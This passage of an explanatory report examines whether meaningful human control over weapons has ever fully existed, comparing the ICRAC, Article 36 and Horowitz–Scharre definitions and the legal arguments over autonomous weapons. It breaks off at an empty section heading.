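# Whether Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Has Ever Fully Existed in Warfare

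## What the question asks and what control over a weapon consists of

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should have real control over the use of force, not just press a button. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that such control requires full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of stopping the attack. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, the American defence analysts Horowitz and Scharre (2015) answered that people have used weapons without that awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a definition hardly ever met in war is of little use in judging new weapons.

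The dispute is partly about history and partly about what "control" means. The definition has to come first, because a siege engineer and a drone crew control different things.

### Where the phrase came from

Richard Moyes, head of the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase appeared that April in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a short critique of British policy. The government had told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensor data, and that this would be legal if the control system applied the law of war properly. Article 36 pointed out that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human who set some parameters of its mission. "Human control"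 alone therefore excluded almost nothing, and Article 36 used "meaningful" to mark what the term lacked.

Heather Roff, a political scientist who began working with Moyes on the idea in 2014, writes in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to discuss a ban. This is her memory of a private conversation, but it fits their joint work. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote that "meaningful" mainly signals that somebody still has to define the concept. The idea's political origin does not make it empty, but it does mean that there was never a settled definition by which to judge past weapons.

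Governments took up the idea in the talks on autonomous weapons they have held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and the wording changed. A 2025 background paper by the chair of the talks, in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, has "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its title, and a Reuters report in ThePrint quotes nearly the same words from the draft under discussion in Geneva. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the Washington Post, the United States and Russia then forced the removal of a requirement that people review the targets an AI selects. In November 2026 the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots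 agree to more talks* (2026). The treaty advocate Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes the choice of "elaborate", a weaker verb, to Russia's refusal to accept "negotiate".

### The two lists of requirements

Article 36 asked for information, action and accountability. It said the operator and everyone else responsible for planning need "adequate contextual information" on the target area. They also need to know why a specific object has been identified as a target, what the mission is for, and what immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have in that place. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive step, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome. Article 36 left the list open to additions and applied all of it to individual attacks, while accepting that one attack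 may include several target objects.

ICRAC's list, which Denise Garcia read out in Geneva on 14 May 2014, is harder to meet. ICRAC called its items "minimum necessary conditions", and each of them bundles several demands:

- Awareness. The human who commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack. The same person must also be able to perceive and react to any change or unforeseen situation that has arisen since the planning of the attack. A good map and yesterday's reconnaissance are not enough for this; somebody has to keep looking.
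- Deliberation. There must be "active cognitive participation in the attack", together with enough time to think about the nature of the target, whether striking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental effects are likely or possible.
- Interruption. There must be a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack.

These three conditions together form what this report calls the strict standard. How strict it is depends partly on how one reads the condition about interruption. Horowitz and Scharre took it to mean calling back a projectile in flight, which no slinger or archer could do. But ICRAC's text concerns the attack and does not mention the projectile. A battery commander who orders a ceasefire after the opening salvo has suspended an attack, even though the shells already in the air will land. Many old weapons meet the condition on this milder reading,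 at least when they fire more than once. The condition about awareness is harder to read mildly because it includes the words "full" and "any".

The lists also differ in what they leave out. Article 36's list does not include the ability to stop an attack once it has begun, and ICRAC's three conditions do not include accountability. A catapult crew with a competent scout could plausibly meet Article 36's conditions but not ICRAC's.

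### Five parts of control

Put the two lists together and control over an attack comes apart into five pieces:

1. Choosing the target: a person settles which object, group or individual the weapon is to strike.
2. Knowing what is in the target area: a person has a true and sufficiently recent picture of who and what is there, including people nobody means to hit.
3. Foreseeing the effects: a person can predict, within tolerable limits, where the weapon will strike and what it will do.
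4. Being able to stop the attack: a person can call it off, before release or after.
5. Being answerable for it: an identifiable person has to account for the outcome.

Release here means the moment a weapon leaves its user's hands, whether by throwing, firing, dropping, laying or activating it.

Other writers divide control into different elements. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists awareness, "weaponeering" (fitting the weapon to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Roff and Moyes put more weight on the technology, which they say should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its user. Most of these additional elements help the user foresee the weapon's effects. Nobody can foresee the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, and limiting where and when it operates is one way to make it predictable.

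Some parts of control can be present without the others, and different people may hold them. The operator fires or launches the weapon, while the commander decides whether, where and against what to use it. A gunner who aims a howitzer at map coordinates has usually not chosen the target and cannot see it. The commander may have chosen it, and a forward observer may be able to see it. Fire is unobserved when no one on the firing side can see the target area at the time, and knowledge of the area then rests on older reports or guesswork. Horowitz and Scharre accept this division of labour as normal, so long as each person answers for their own share of the decision. ICRAC's stricter wording allows the person to be a commander or an operator, but requires the same person to have both the awareness and the ability to react.

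### Control over the weapon, the attack and the war

An account of control must also specify what is controlled. In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without Article 36's qualifier "over individual attacks", so it could equally mean control over weapon systems or over their critical functions.

Control over the weapon is physical and technical. An archer has it until the arrow leaves the string, and the pilot of a remotely operated aircraft has it for as long as the radio link holds. Control over the attack means that someone with a fair idea of what will follow decides the target, time, place and means. Control over the war belongs mostly to governments and high commands, which decide what weapons to buy, how to train the people who use them, what rules of engagement to issue and whom to punish afterwards.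 A crew can control its gun perfectly without knowing what its shells will hit. A commander can also have good control over an attack when nobody can steer the weapon, as when he orders stones thrown at a wall that will still be there when they land.

Roff and Moyes describe control as something people build through design and training before a conflict, judgement in the attack during it, and accountability afterwards. But they consider the tactical level decisive. In their view, a general's orders for a campaign do not amount to control over each attack within it. The law of war defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, though whether the word covers one strike or a larger operation is disputed. In a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff stresses that the concept refers to processes and rules that humans create and run, and never meant a physical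 hold on the weapon.

### The legal duties and the "loop"

Three duties in the law of war recur throughout the debate. Distinction is the duty to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take before and during an attack to spare civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires specific precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". All three duties bind people, not weapons. They also depend on different parts of control. Distinction requires choice and knowledge, while proportionality requires some foresight.

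An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. The CCW's expert group adopted a longer description on 4 September 2026. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers any combination of weapons and technical components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the human operating it. Sari worries that in a network of sensors and launchers, nobody may be able to say in advance which components make up the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. That wording suits a campaign, but it doesn't help answer the historical question because it builds the absence of control into the definition.

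Soldiers and diplomats often sort weapons by a person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. A person in the loop must approve each strike, a person on the loop watches and can stop the weapon, and a person out of the loop can do neither. Automatic guns such as Phalanx, which shoot down missiles approaching a ship, usually work with a human on the loop. ICRAC's statement of May 2014 allowed that such weapons "may be acceptable" in defence against military objects because they perform a small set of defined actions in uncluttered surroundings under constant watch. This concession is notable because a person has little time to deliberate when a missile is seconds away.

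The loop terms cover approval and interruption but not what the person knows. Horowitz and Scharre borrow an example in which someone sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. That person is in the loop for every shot but has no meaningful control.

### What "fully" adds

Horowitz and Scharre place killing an enemy directly with a sword, an axe, a knife or bare hands at the opposite end of the scale from the light bulb. A swordsman chooses and sees his opponent, knows roughly what the blade will do, can stop the blow until very late, and is clearly the one who struck. This kind of combat is therefore the strongest candidate for full control.

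Control has "fully" existed only if all five parts were present at once, each to a high degree. Someone can deny that this has ever happened and still hold that commanders have usually chosen their targets and answered for the results. How high the degree must be is a separate choice, and it distinguishes "full" control from "adequate" control. The word "ever" is also ambiguous. If one clean sword stroke is enough, the answer is yes, but the question is only worth asking about warfare as armies have generally waged it, which for most of its history has included weapons that leave the hand. Even in a battle fought with swords, the general who ordered the charge had far less control over each blow than the swordsman did.

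### How old the user's knowledge is at impact

Two things limit what a user can know about a strike after releasing a weapon. The first is spread, usually measured by the circular error probable, which is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the shots fall. If the misses follow a bell curve centred on the aim point and equally wide in every direction, one shot in sixteen lands more than twice that radius from the aim point.

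The other limit is time. Suppose the user sees the target area perfectly at the moment of release and sees nothing afterwards. A civilian there sets off at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. Over level ground and without air resistance, a projectile launched at angle θ to a range R stays up for √(2R tan θ / g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A trebuchet stone launched at 45 degrees to a range of 200 metres stays up for 6.4 seconds. A shell that travels 15 kilometres takes about 50 seconds at an elevation of 39 degrees, and 55 at 45 degrees. The cruise missile in the table flies straight at a steady 240 metres per second and receives no new instructions on the way.

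| Weapon | Distance | Time from release to impact | How far the walker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trebuchet stone | 200 m | about 6 seconds | about 9 m |
| Artillery shell | 15 km | about 50 seconds | about 70 m |
| Cruise missile | 1,000 km | about 70 minutes | nearly 6 km |
| Mine | none | possibly years | anywhere |

Air resistance would change the times for the stone and the shell somewhat, but not their order of magnitude. The area the walker could be in grows faster than the distance he can walk, because he may go in any direction. He could be anywhere in a circle of about 250 square metres when the stone lands, and in one of more than 100 square kilometres when the missile does.

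These figures generously assume a perfect view of the target at release. If the last look came ten minutes earlier, the walker could have gone another 840 metres. That raises the possible distance from 9 metres to about 850 for the stone and from 70 metres to about 910 for the shell, so nearly all of the uncertainty about the walker's position arises before release. The type of target also matters. Knowledge of a castle wall or a bridge can stay accurate for months, while knowledge of who is standing beside it goes out of date in seconds. A soldier who lays a mine may know the ground perfectly that day but cannot know who will step there three years later.

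## The case that strict human control has never existed

ICRAC presented its conditions in May 2014. In July, Scharre challenged them on historical grounds in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, writing that it was hard to take the list seriously as a minimum standard when vast numbers of existing weapons fail to meet it and nobody objects to them. He added that, read strictly, the list would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. In March 2015, Horowitz and Scharre extended the argument to the sling and to the first person who threw a rock in anger and could not call it back.

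### The argument in steps

Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. ICRAC's three conditions are a minimum. Anyone who uses a weapon without meeting all of them lacks meaningful control.
2. People who use projectiles have hardly ever had full, up-to-date awareness of the target area. Until modern guided weapons arrived, they also could not stop or redirect a projectile in flight.
3. So almost every weapon since the catapult falls below the minimum.
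4. Yet most of these weapons are acceptable. Armies have used them for a long time, and no one now objects.
5. A minimum standard should not exclude most of the weapons that people accept. A definition meant for the debate on autonomous weapons should also show how they differ from older ones.
6. ICRAC's conditions fail on both counts, so they are the wrong definition.

Step 5 combines two complaints about ICRAC's list, and only the first needs step 4. The first is that the list would outlaw older weapons, which is no objection if those weapons were not acceptable after all. The second is that the list is not useful. Even if every catapult and howitzer had been wrong to use, a diplomat could not learn what a self-targeting drone has changed from a test that the drone and a howitzer both fail. In a shorter version for Just Security, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that a definition excluding long-accepted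 weapons "undoubtedly misses the essence of what is new about autonomy".

The argument targets two of ICRAC's conditions, awareness and interruption, and is stronger against awareness. Horowitz and Scharre interpret "full" awareness as "perfect, real-time" awareness. ICRAC does not use that phrase, but its requirement that the user be able to react to "any change" comes close to it. If an order to cease fire satisfies the interruption condition, the argument rests on awareness alone.

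They accept the condition about deliberation, agreeing with ICRAC and Article 36 that control requires informed action by a human. Roff and Moyes start from the same idea when they write that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense.

### How control varies in modern combat

Before proposing a standard, Horowitz and Scharre looked at five kinds of engagement. In one, on the ground, a commander sends a squad into a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior officer has set the rules of engagement, the local commander approves the mission, and each soldier decides whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre count all these decisions as meaningful, though the senior officer may have time to think through the consequences while a soldier coming through the door may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from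 a civilian.

In air-to-air combat, a pilot may have only seconds to decide. Beyond visual range, everything the pilot knows about the enemy aircraft comes from sensors and processors, and after launch an onboard computer guides the missile. In air attacks on ground targets, who makes the decisions depends on the mission. For a fixed target planned in advance, lawyers, staff and commanders decide what to hit, and the pilot may do no more than carry out the strike. If a threat appears during the mission, the pilot may have to decide quickly and alone. When aircraft support troops, a controller on the ground may be mainly responsible.

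At sea, commanders firing missiles or torpedoes rely heavily on computers to find and identify the target and guide the weapon to it. People have the least direct control over automatic defences. At least 30 countries have systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or planes without a person pressing a button for each target. People still set the rules for these systems, decide when to switch them on, and monitor them, ready to switch them off.

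These cases involve different kinds of control, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale. The crew of an automatic gun has almost no time to deliberate about each target but can stop the gun, whereas an archer cannot stop an arrow in flight. A planned air strike may involve more deliberation than any other case in the survey, but most of it is done before take-off by people other than the aircrew. The soldier in the doorway sees his target directly but has no time to deliberate.

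So the survey also raises doubts about the condition that Horowitz and Scharre do not challenge, "sufficient time for deliberation". ICRAC's text does not specify whose deliberation counts. If the person who fires must have that time, the soldier and the fighter pilot often do not meet the condition, but most of the cases do if it is enough that somebody in the chain of command deliberated.

### The replacement definition

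In place of ICRAC's conditions, Horowitz and Scharre propose three "essential components" of meaningful human control:

- Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have sufficient information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- The design and testing of the weapon and the training of its operators ensure effective control over its use.

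The main change is from "full" to "sufficient" information, which is close to Article 36's "adequate". The definition also no longer includes a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre hold that a trained operator has effective control even over a "fire and forget" missile, which nobody can recall, because the operator understands how it will behave and what its limits are. Of the five parts of control, they rely on foresight where ICRAC relied on interruption.

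This definition is more usable than ICRAC's, but it cannot serve as evidence that meaningful control has existed. Horowitz and Scharre took weapons in current use, judged that people control them meaningfully "in one sense or another", and based the definition on what those cases had in common, so the cases will meet it. The definition also makes the amount of information a person needs depend on the law. When the law demanded little of a bomber crew, the crew could have had "sufficient" information while knowing very little about who was below.

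### Never, or only very rarely

Horowitz and Scharre call the sword stroke the "Platonic form" of meaningful human control. They object to a definition under which such control has existed "never" in war, "or only very rarely". The phrase "only very rarely" allows for exceptions, which are found in the earliest and most recent periods of military history.

In hand-to-hand combat, one of the oldest forms of warfare, a swordsman meets ICRAC's conditions on awareness and interruption about as well as anyone can. But it is doubtful that he has time to deliberate on the necessity of the blow and its accidental effects, so even this model case of human control may fail a strict reading of ICRAC's list.

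Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that commanders can now redirect some modern, advanced weapons after launch. Scharre noted in 2014 that many next-generation munitions include a communications link for retargeting in flight. He wrote that armed forces want such links for their own reasons, because a person in the loop makes a weapon less likely to miss or to hit friendly troops or civilians. A drone crew that has watched a road for hours and can still steer its missile away would come close to meeting all three conditions. The ability to retarget fits badly with a later passage in the 2015 paper, which says that requirements to abort or retarget a launched weapon "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare". Nobody could do this for most of history, but there was precedent by 2015.

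### Different conclusions from the same premise

Several writers accept that a weapon largely escapes its user on release, and they draw different conclusions from it.

Scharre concludes that ICRAC chose the wrong standard. He proposes asking instead who selects the specific target or group of targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person does, and fully autonomous if the machine does, unless a person is on the loop. A catapult meets this standard for human control because a person chooses the wall it is fired at. Scharre thought that only two weapons existing in 2014 were fully autonomous. He wrote that such weapons raise "very serious challenges" and that an idealised account of control distracts from those challenges.

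In her 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff writes that no weapon has ever been under "absolute physical control". Users of slings, longbows and nuclear weapons all lose physical control at release, and better engineering only narrows the range of probable effects. To describe control through rules and processes, she uses American military doctrine, which distinguishes "positive control", the assurance that forces carry out authorised instructions, from "negative control", the prevention of unauthorised use.

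Her historical claim is very hard to refute because it is about "absolute" control. An operator who steers a missile all the way to its target still lacks absolute control, because the link might fail, but has far more physical control than a slinger. The premise shows only that physical control has always been incomplete, not that it plays no part.

Roff also says that nobody in the debate required absolute physical control. Nobody explicitly did, but ICRAC's condition about aborting an attack comes fairly close if it means calling back the projectile. She worries that people who insist on a human pulling the trigger will end up preferring an unguided bomb or mortar to a more accurate weapon that would do less harm. This is a fair criticism of anyone who equates control with pulling the trigger, but it has less force against ICRAC, since an unguided mortar bomb fails ICRAC's conditions too.

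Others conclude from this premise that AI weapons are not fundamentally new. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) places them in a long development that has separated those who use force from those who suffer it, through long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons fired from a distance. The telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile also shortened the time for decisions. Filler argues that AI speeds up these changes without altering the moral structure. Responsibility stays with human commanders, and any gap in accountability results from what institutions choose or neglect to do.

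Distance, though, is a poor measure of control. Filler points out that drone crews may be very far from their targets but watch them for long periods in high definition and often feel close to them. Such a crew may know much more about a target than a gunner a few kilometres away. A howitzer crew also fires from a distance, but a person still chooses the target. A machine that chooses the target changes a different part of control, so it does not simply continue the trend toward greater distance. Scharre and Filler agree about the catapult and the howitzer but disagree about whether having a machine choose the target is a new kind of problem.

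Wood (2026), who writes on military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, takes this argument furthest. He argues that if control had to be direct and simultaneous with the strike, laying anti-tank mines, launching fire-and-forget missiles and firing long-range artillery would be inherently wrong, and he thinks they clearly are not. In his view, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade, even though he cannot be certain that no civilian is inside. Wood adds that if a gust of wind were enough to destroy meaningful control, such control would be possible only in fair weather. He calls the requirement of control during the attack a "ban in disguise", and he concludes that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that selects its own targets with nobody watching, provided they understand it and have limited where, when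 and against what it operates.

These examples show that a person can keep some control over a weapon without current knowledge or the power to recall it. They support Wood's conclusion about self-targeting weapons much less, because the soldier with the grenade chose the building and the gunner fired at a place that somebody had chosen. Of his examples, the anti-tank mine is the closest precedent, since nobody chooses the particular tank that sets it off.

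### Weak points in the argument

States often make rules because past practice was bad, so a weapon's long use does not settle whether it meets a proper standard. In a paper on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), points to anti-personnel mines. States first restricted these mines and required precautions in their use. Many governments then decided that the weapon was at fault rather than the standard, and prohibited the mines entirely because of their indiscriminate effects. A mine-layer does not know who will step on the mine, and ICRAC's condition about awareness would rule out such ignorance.

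The example also weakens step 4. Scharre speaks of weapons to which no one "presently" objects, but which weapons people object to changes over time. Before the campaign against mines, someone making the same argument could have listed mines as accepted weapons. Horowitz and Scharre describe automatic defences as free of serious controversy for decades, but even these attracted some controversy in 2014. ICRAC accepted them with qualifications, and called for caution about expanding their role and for international discussion of it.

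Horowitz and Scharre argue on practical grounds that states are unlikely to adopt a definition of meaningful human control that rules out weapons in everyday use, especially if some of those weapons make civilian casualties less likely. The Geneva talks have since moved to "context-appropriate" judgement and control, which fits their prediction. But even if they are right about which definition governments will accept, that does not show what control consists of.

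However, anyone who defends ICRAC's conditions as a demand for better conduct than that of past armies accepts that those armies did not meet them, and so agrees with Scharre on the historical question. The defence may still justify the conditions as a rule for the future.

Another defence of ICRAC's list is to treat it as an ideal. Scharre allowed that it might describe an "idealized version of human control", but objected to ICRAC calling it a minimum. An ideal that no weapon meets can still be used to rank weapons by how far they fall short. Neither a trebuchet nor a cruise missile gives its user full awareness of the target, but a civilian can walk only a few metres before the stone lands and several kilometres before the missile does. This partly answers the complaint that ICRAC's conditions do not distinguish between weapons. It does little to identify what is new about autonomy, because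 an old-fashioned mine ranks below the missile and might well rank below a self-targeting drone that flies for ten minutes over a battlefield.

### What ICRAC's members wrote afterwards

ICRAC had allowed for possible exceptions before Scharre published his objection. In the *Closing statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), read out two days after the conditions, the political scientist Frank Sauer told delegates that a general ban might permit some purely defensive automated systems. ICRAC had also said that humans need to exercise control "to counter the limitations of automation". On a charitable reading, then, its conditions were meant for weapons with automated targeting and did not rule out the catapult. But the text refers to weapons systems in general, and the defensive guns that might be exempted are themselves automated and leave little time for deliberation.

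*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by ICRAC's chair (Sharkey, 2018), split the three conditions from 2014 into five but kept nearly all of the original wording. The final list says that a commander or operator "should" meet the conditions, where the 2014 text had "must". It also requires full awareness "at the time of initiating a specific attack". That addition makes the awareness condition easier to meet for the catapult crew, who may well see the wall when they release the stone, but not for gunners who fire at a place nobody can see. The list still requires a means to abort the attack.

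Sharkey calls this level of control "the ideal" but describes the same conditions as "necessary" in the conclusion, so the confusion between an ideal and a minimum that Scharre had criticised remains. The guidelines are stricter than the 2014 statement in one respect, because Sharkey rejects any arrangement in which a program selects the target and a person has only a short time to veto it, and he makes no exception for defensive guns.

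Two other members of ICRAC, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, made a clearer concession. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), they cite Horowitz and Scharre and accept that a single strict formula for all weapons risks banning some whose lawfulness nobody has disputed. They are just as critical of the Dutch government's position that control at the planning stage is enough, because the situation may change after a weapon is launched, especially where civilians are present.

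They propose a default rule with exceptions. By default, a person selects the target or chooses among several that a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, depending on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. For a planned attack on a known military target, a person might only need to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Supervision with a power of veto might be enough for systems such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. They consider meaningful control incompatible with a weapon that attacks with no human involvement after activation. The later version, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021), limits the exception for supervised weapons to defences against objects such as shells and missiles.

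This change largely removes the catapult from the dispute. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control differ mainly in who selects the target, which is also what Scharre proposed to ask in 2014. A catapult crew and a howitzer battery have the highest level of control on their scale, however little they know about the people near the target. Scharre and these two members of ICRAC now agree on which feature of a weapon to look at, but they still disagree about policy, since Scharre offers a way of sorting weapons and they want binding limits on how states use them.

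In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, an article on mines and weapon autonomy, Wood sees a similar shift in Sauer (2024), which he cites as evidence that critics are coming to regard a requirement of control over each "individual attack" as untenable. He also interprets Sauer as accepting that people can make a weapon more predictable in advance by combining several kinds of sensor, though he notes that Sauer's discussion covers only anti-tank mines.

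Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, has kept to a different argument. Speaking for ICRAC (2025) at an informal meeting of states in May 2025, he said that new law on autonomous weapons should rest on ethics, particularly human dignity. The catapult example doesn't count against this argument, because a stone's inaccuracy has no bearing on whether a machine may decide to kill someone. Horowitz and Scharre had already described a related view in 2015, citing Asaro's work. On that view, the law has always assumed human control, and nobody needed to say so because there had never been a way to use force without it. This historical claim is nearly the reverse of Horowitz and Scharre's own.

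## The case that people kept control until weapons began choosing targets

The catapult also supports the opposite conclusion. On this view, people control a weapon when they decide what it is used against, where and when. A catapult's crew choose a wall, decide when to release the stone and know whose orders they are following. They often do not know who is near the wall, and they cannot stop the stone once they release it. It may fall short or hit a house behind the wall, but the crew still chose the target and the timing. By this standard, people kept control through every increase in range from the bow to the howitzer.

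*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says that machines have long served in war but "humans have always dictated how they are used". Scharre and his colleague Sayler, in a brief for the think tank CNAS (2016), place the change at the same point. People would program and launch an autonomous weapon, which would then select its own targets over a wide area. So opponents and defenders of such weapons largely agree about what is new.

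"Always" is too strong, since mines and homing torpedoes are exceptions. The line also fits poorly with the definition of control that Human Rights Watch and IHRC take from Article 36, which includes the effects of a weapon's use. Gunners have often had little control over those effects. The memorandum cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons as precedents. A person chooses the moment and the initial target of such an attack, but nobody controls where the agent spreads afterwards. By that standard, choosing the target is not enough. Anyone who says the catapult crew had control needs a narrower definition, in which choosing the target is enough and poor foresight only makes the choice more dangerous.

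### An unstated principle in the law of war

Asaro (2012) made the legal case for this view in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He argued that the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement, because they were written for human agents.

Asaro starts from what the law requires people to do. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the ICRC's guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, either to military operations or to protected people and objects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step. And its purpose must be to support one side to the detriment of the other. A man carrying a rifle down a village street may meet all three conditions, or he may be protecting his family from looters. Someone has to interpret his situation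 and purpose. Asaro concludes that the law imposes a duty to deliberate about the lives an attack may take, rather than prescribing a calculation, and that a machine cannot perform that duty for anyone, however few mistakes it makes. If software ever distinguished civilians from fighters better than soldiers do, he would have it advise the soldiers.

He also argues from the chain of command. Officers delegate authority to people who can bear responsibility for it, and must then oversee how those people use it. A weapon cannot bear responsibility, so nobody can delegate to it the decision to kill. This problem does not arise with a catapult, because its crew delegate no decision to it.

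Horowitz and Scharre summarise Asaro as making the historical half of the claim, that nobody could use force without direct human control. Asaro does not go that far in his 2012 article, where he acknowledges that autonomous weapons have precursors, including mines, traps, certain guided missiles and some automatic defences. The claim is false if it covers all weapons, since governments were already restricting automatic sea mines in 1907. It is much more plausible if limited to most weapons.

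The law can assume something without requiring it, as traffic rules written for coachmen assumed a horse. Asaro can answer that the rules do require deliberation. But a commander who thinks carefully before sending a self-targeting weapon over an empty desert has deliberated too. To exclude that case, Asaro needs the stronger principle that a person must make an informed decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force", and he wants a new treaty to establish it.

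Others deny that existing law contains such a principle. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* examines Article 57 and the practice and statements of states, and concludes that the law does not currently require human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. Asaro co-founded ICRAC, which issued a declaration against machines deciding on the use of force. But ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* says of that declaration, "We declared a new principle," and adds that nobody claimed to be able to prove it from any body of law. The historical claim that people kept control can still be true, because soldiers may have made these decisions for centuries without any law requiring them to.

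### Why the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want a person to decide

Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, said in a 2011 speech quoted by Asaro that deploying truly autonomous weapons would be a "paradigm shift" in how people fight. He said a robot might act more cautiously than a person, but doubted that programmers could make one follow the law reliably in battle. The ICRC has since concentrated on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that are unpredictable by design. Its legal argument for the first ban is that sparing civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters takes hard judgements about conduct, intent and causation that people must make in the context of a specific attack.

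Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a soldier who must tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding the intentions behind the person's actions. The 2016 memorandum adds that people read tone of voice and body language, and that empathy can restrain them from killing. Human Rights Watch also appeals to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies.

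These are reasons to prefer a person at close range, but they are much weaker evidence that people had control in the past. A gunner firing at map coordinates cannot see or hear the people at the target. If control requires reading faces and voices, artillery crews lost it long before anyone built an autonomous weapon. Heller (2023) objects more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a very specific kind of human, who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Asaro had already argued that the allowances people make for soldiers under stress should not set the standard. That is a reasonable defence of an ideal, but the claim about the past has to rest on the choice of a target, which frightened and badly informed soldiers could also make.

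### What the human is there to do

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini use the objections to autonomous weapons to identify three roles a person must fill: catching failures before they lead to unlawful attacks, making it possible to hold someone responsible, and acting as the moral agent who decides whether to take a life. In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre had listed very similar concerns, which they called controllability, accountability and moral responsibility. The two sides disagree mainly about how closely a person must be involved to meet these concerns.

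A bowman who notices that the figure on a wall is a child can lower his bow. He cannot stop an arrow after release, but a warped one harms at most the few people near its path, and he can see that something is wrong before he shoots again. An autonomous weapon can fail in recognising its target as well as in reaching it. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machine-learning systems make unexpected and sometimes catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily detect. If nobody looks at the targets, these mistakes go undetected, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that such a weapon could go on to attack many wrong targets. Testing the weapon and restricting where it flies will prevent some of these failures, but only ones that somebody anticipated.

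Responsibility for a war crime depends largely on what the accused intended or knew. If the bowman shoots a man who has thrown down his sword, a court can ask what he saw and meant at that moment. If an autonomous weapon shoots the same man, the commander can say that he did not choose the target and could not have predicted the shot. The designers, testers and legal reviewers can each say that they played only a limited part. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect that in some cases no court could establish that anyone had the required intent or knowledge. Human Rights Watch and IHRC add that commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes only if they could have prevented or punished them, and that nobody can punish a machine. Some responsibility remains, since a commander who knowingly sends an unreliable weapon into a crowded town is culpable for that choice. The bowman may never have faced a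 court, but he had made a decision that a court could judge.

Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* (2026) argues that the law has assumed an identifiable person behind lethal force since the Lieber Code, the rules of land warfare that Abraham Lincoln commissioned during the American Civil War. In its account, AI targeting is the first break with that assumption. But its main example is Israel's Lavender, which listed people for officers to approve as targets. An officer who approves a name in seconds may be exercising very little judgement, though he can still be identified and questioned.

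The bowman has moral agency because he can decide not to shoot. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, stresses that the law of war permits but does not require force against legitimate targets, so a soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that people attacked by an autonomous weapon lose any chance of appealing to the humanity they share with the other side. Long-range weapons had already removed most of this chance, since a man who could plead with a bowman ten paces away cannot plead with one shooting in a volley from 200 metres, or with a gunner beyond the horizon. But somebody who could have held fire still decided to attack that target, and a commander gives up that decision when the weapon selects the target.

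### Missing the target and choosing the wrong one

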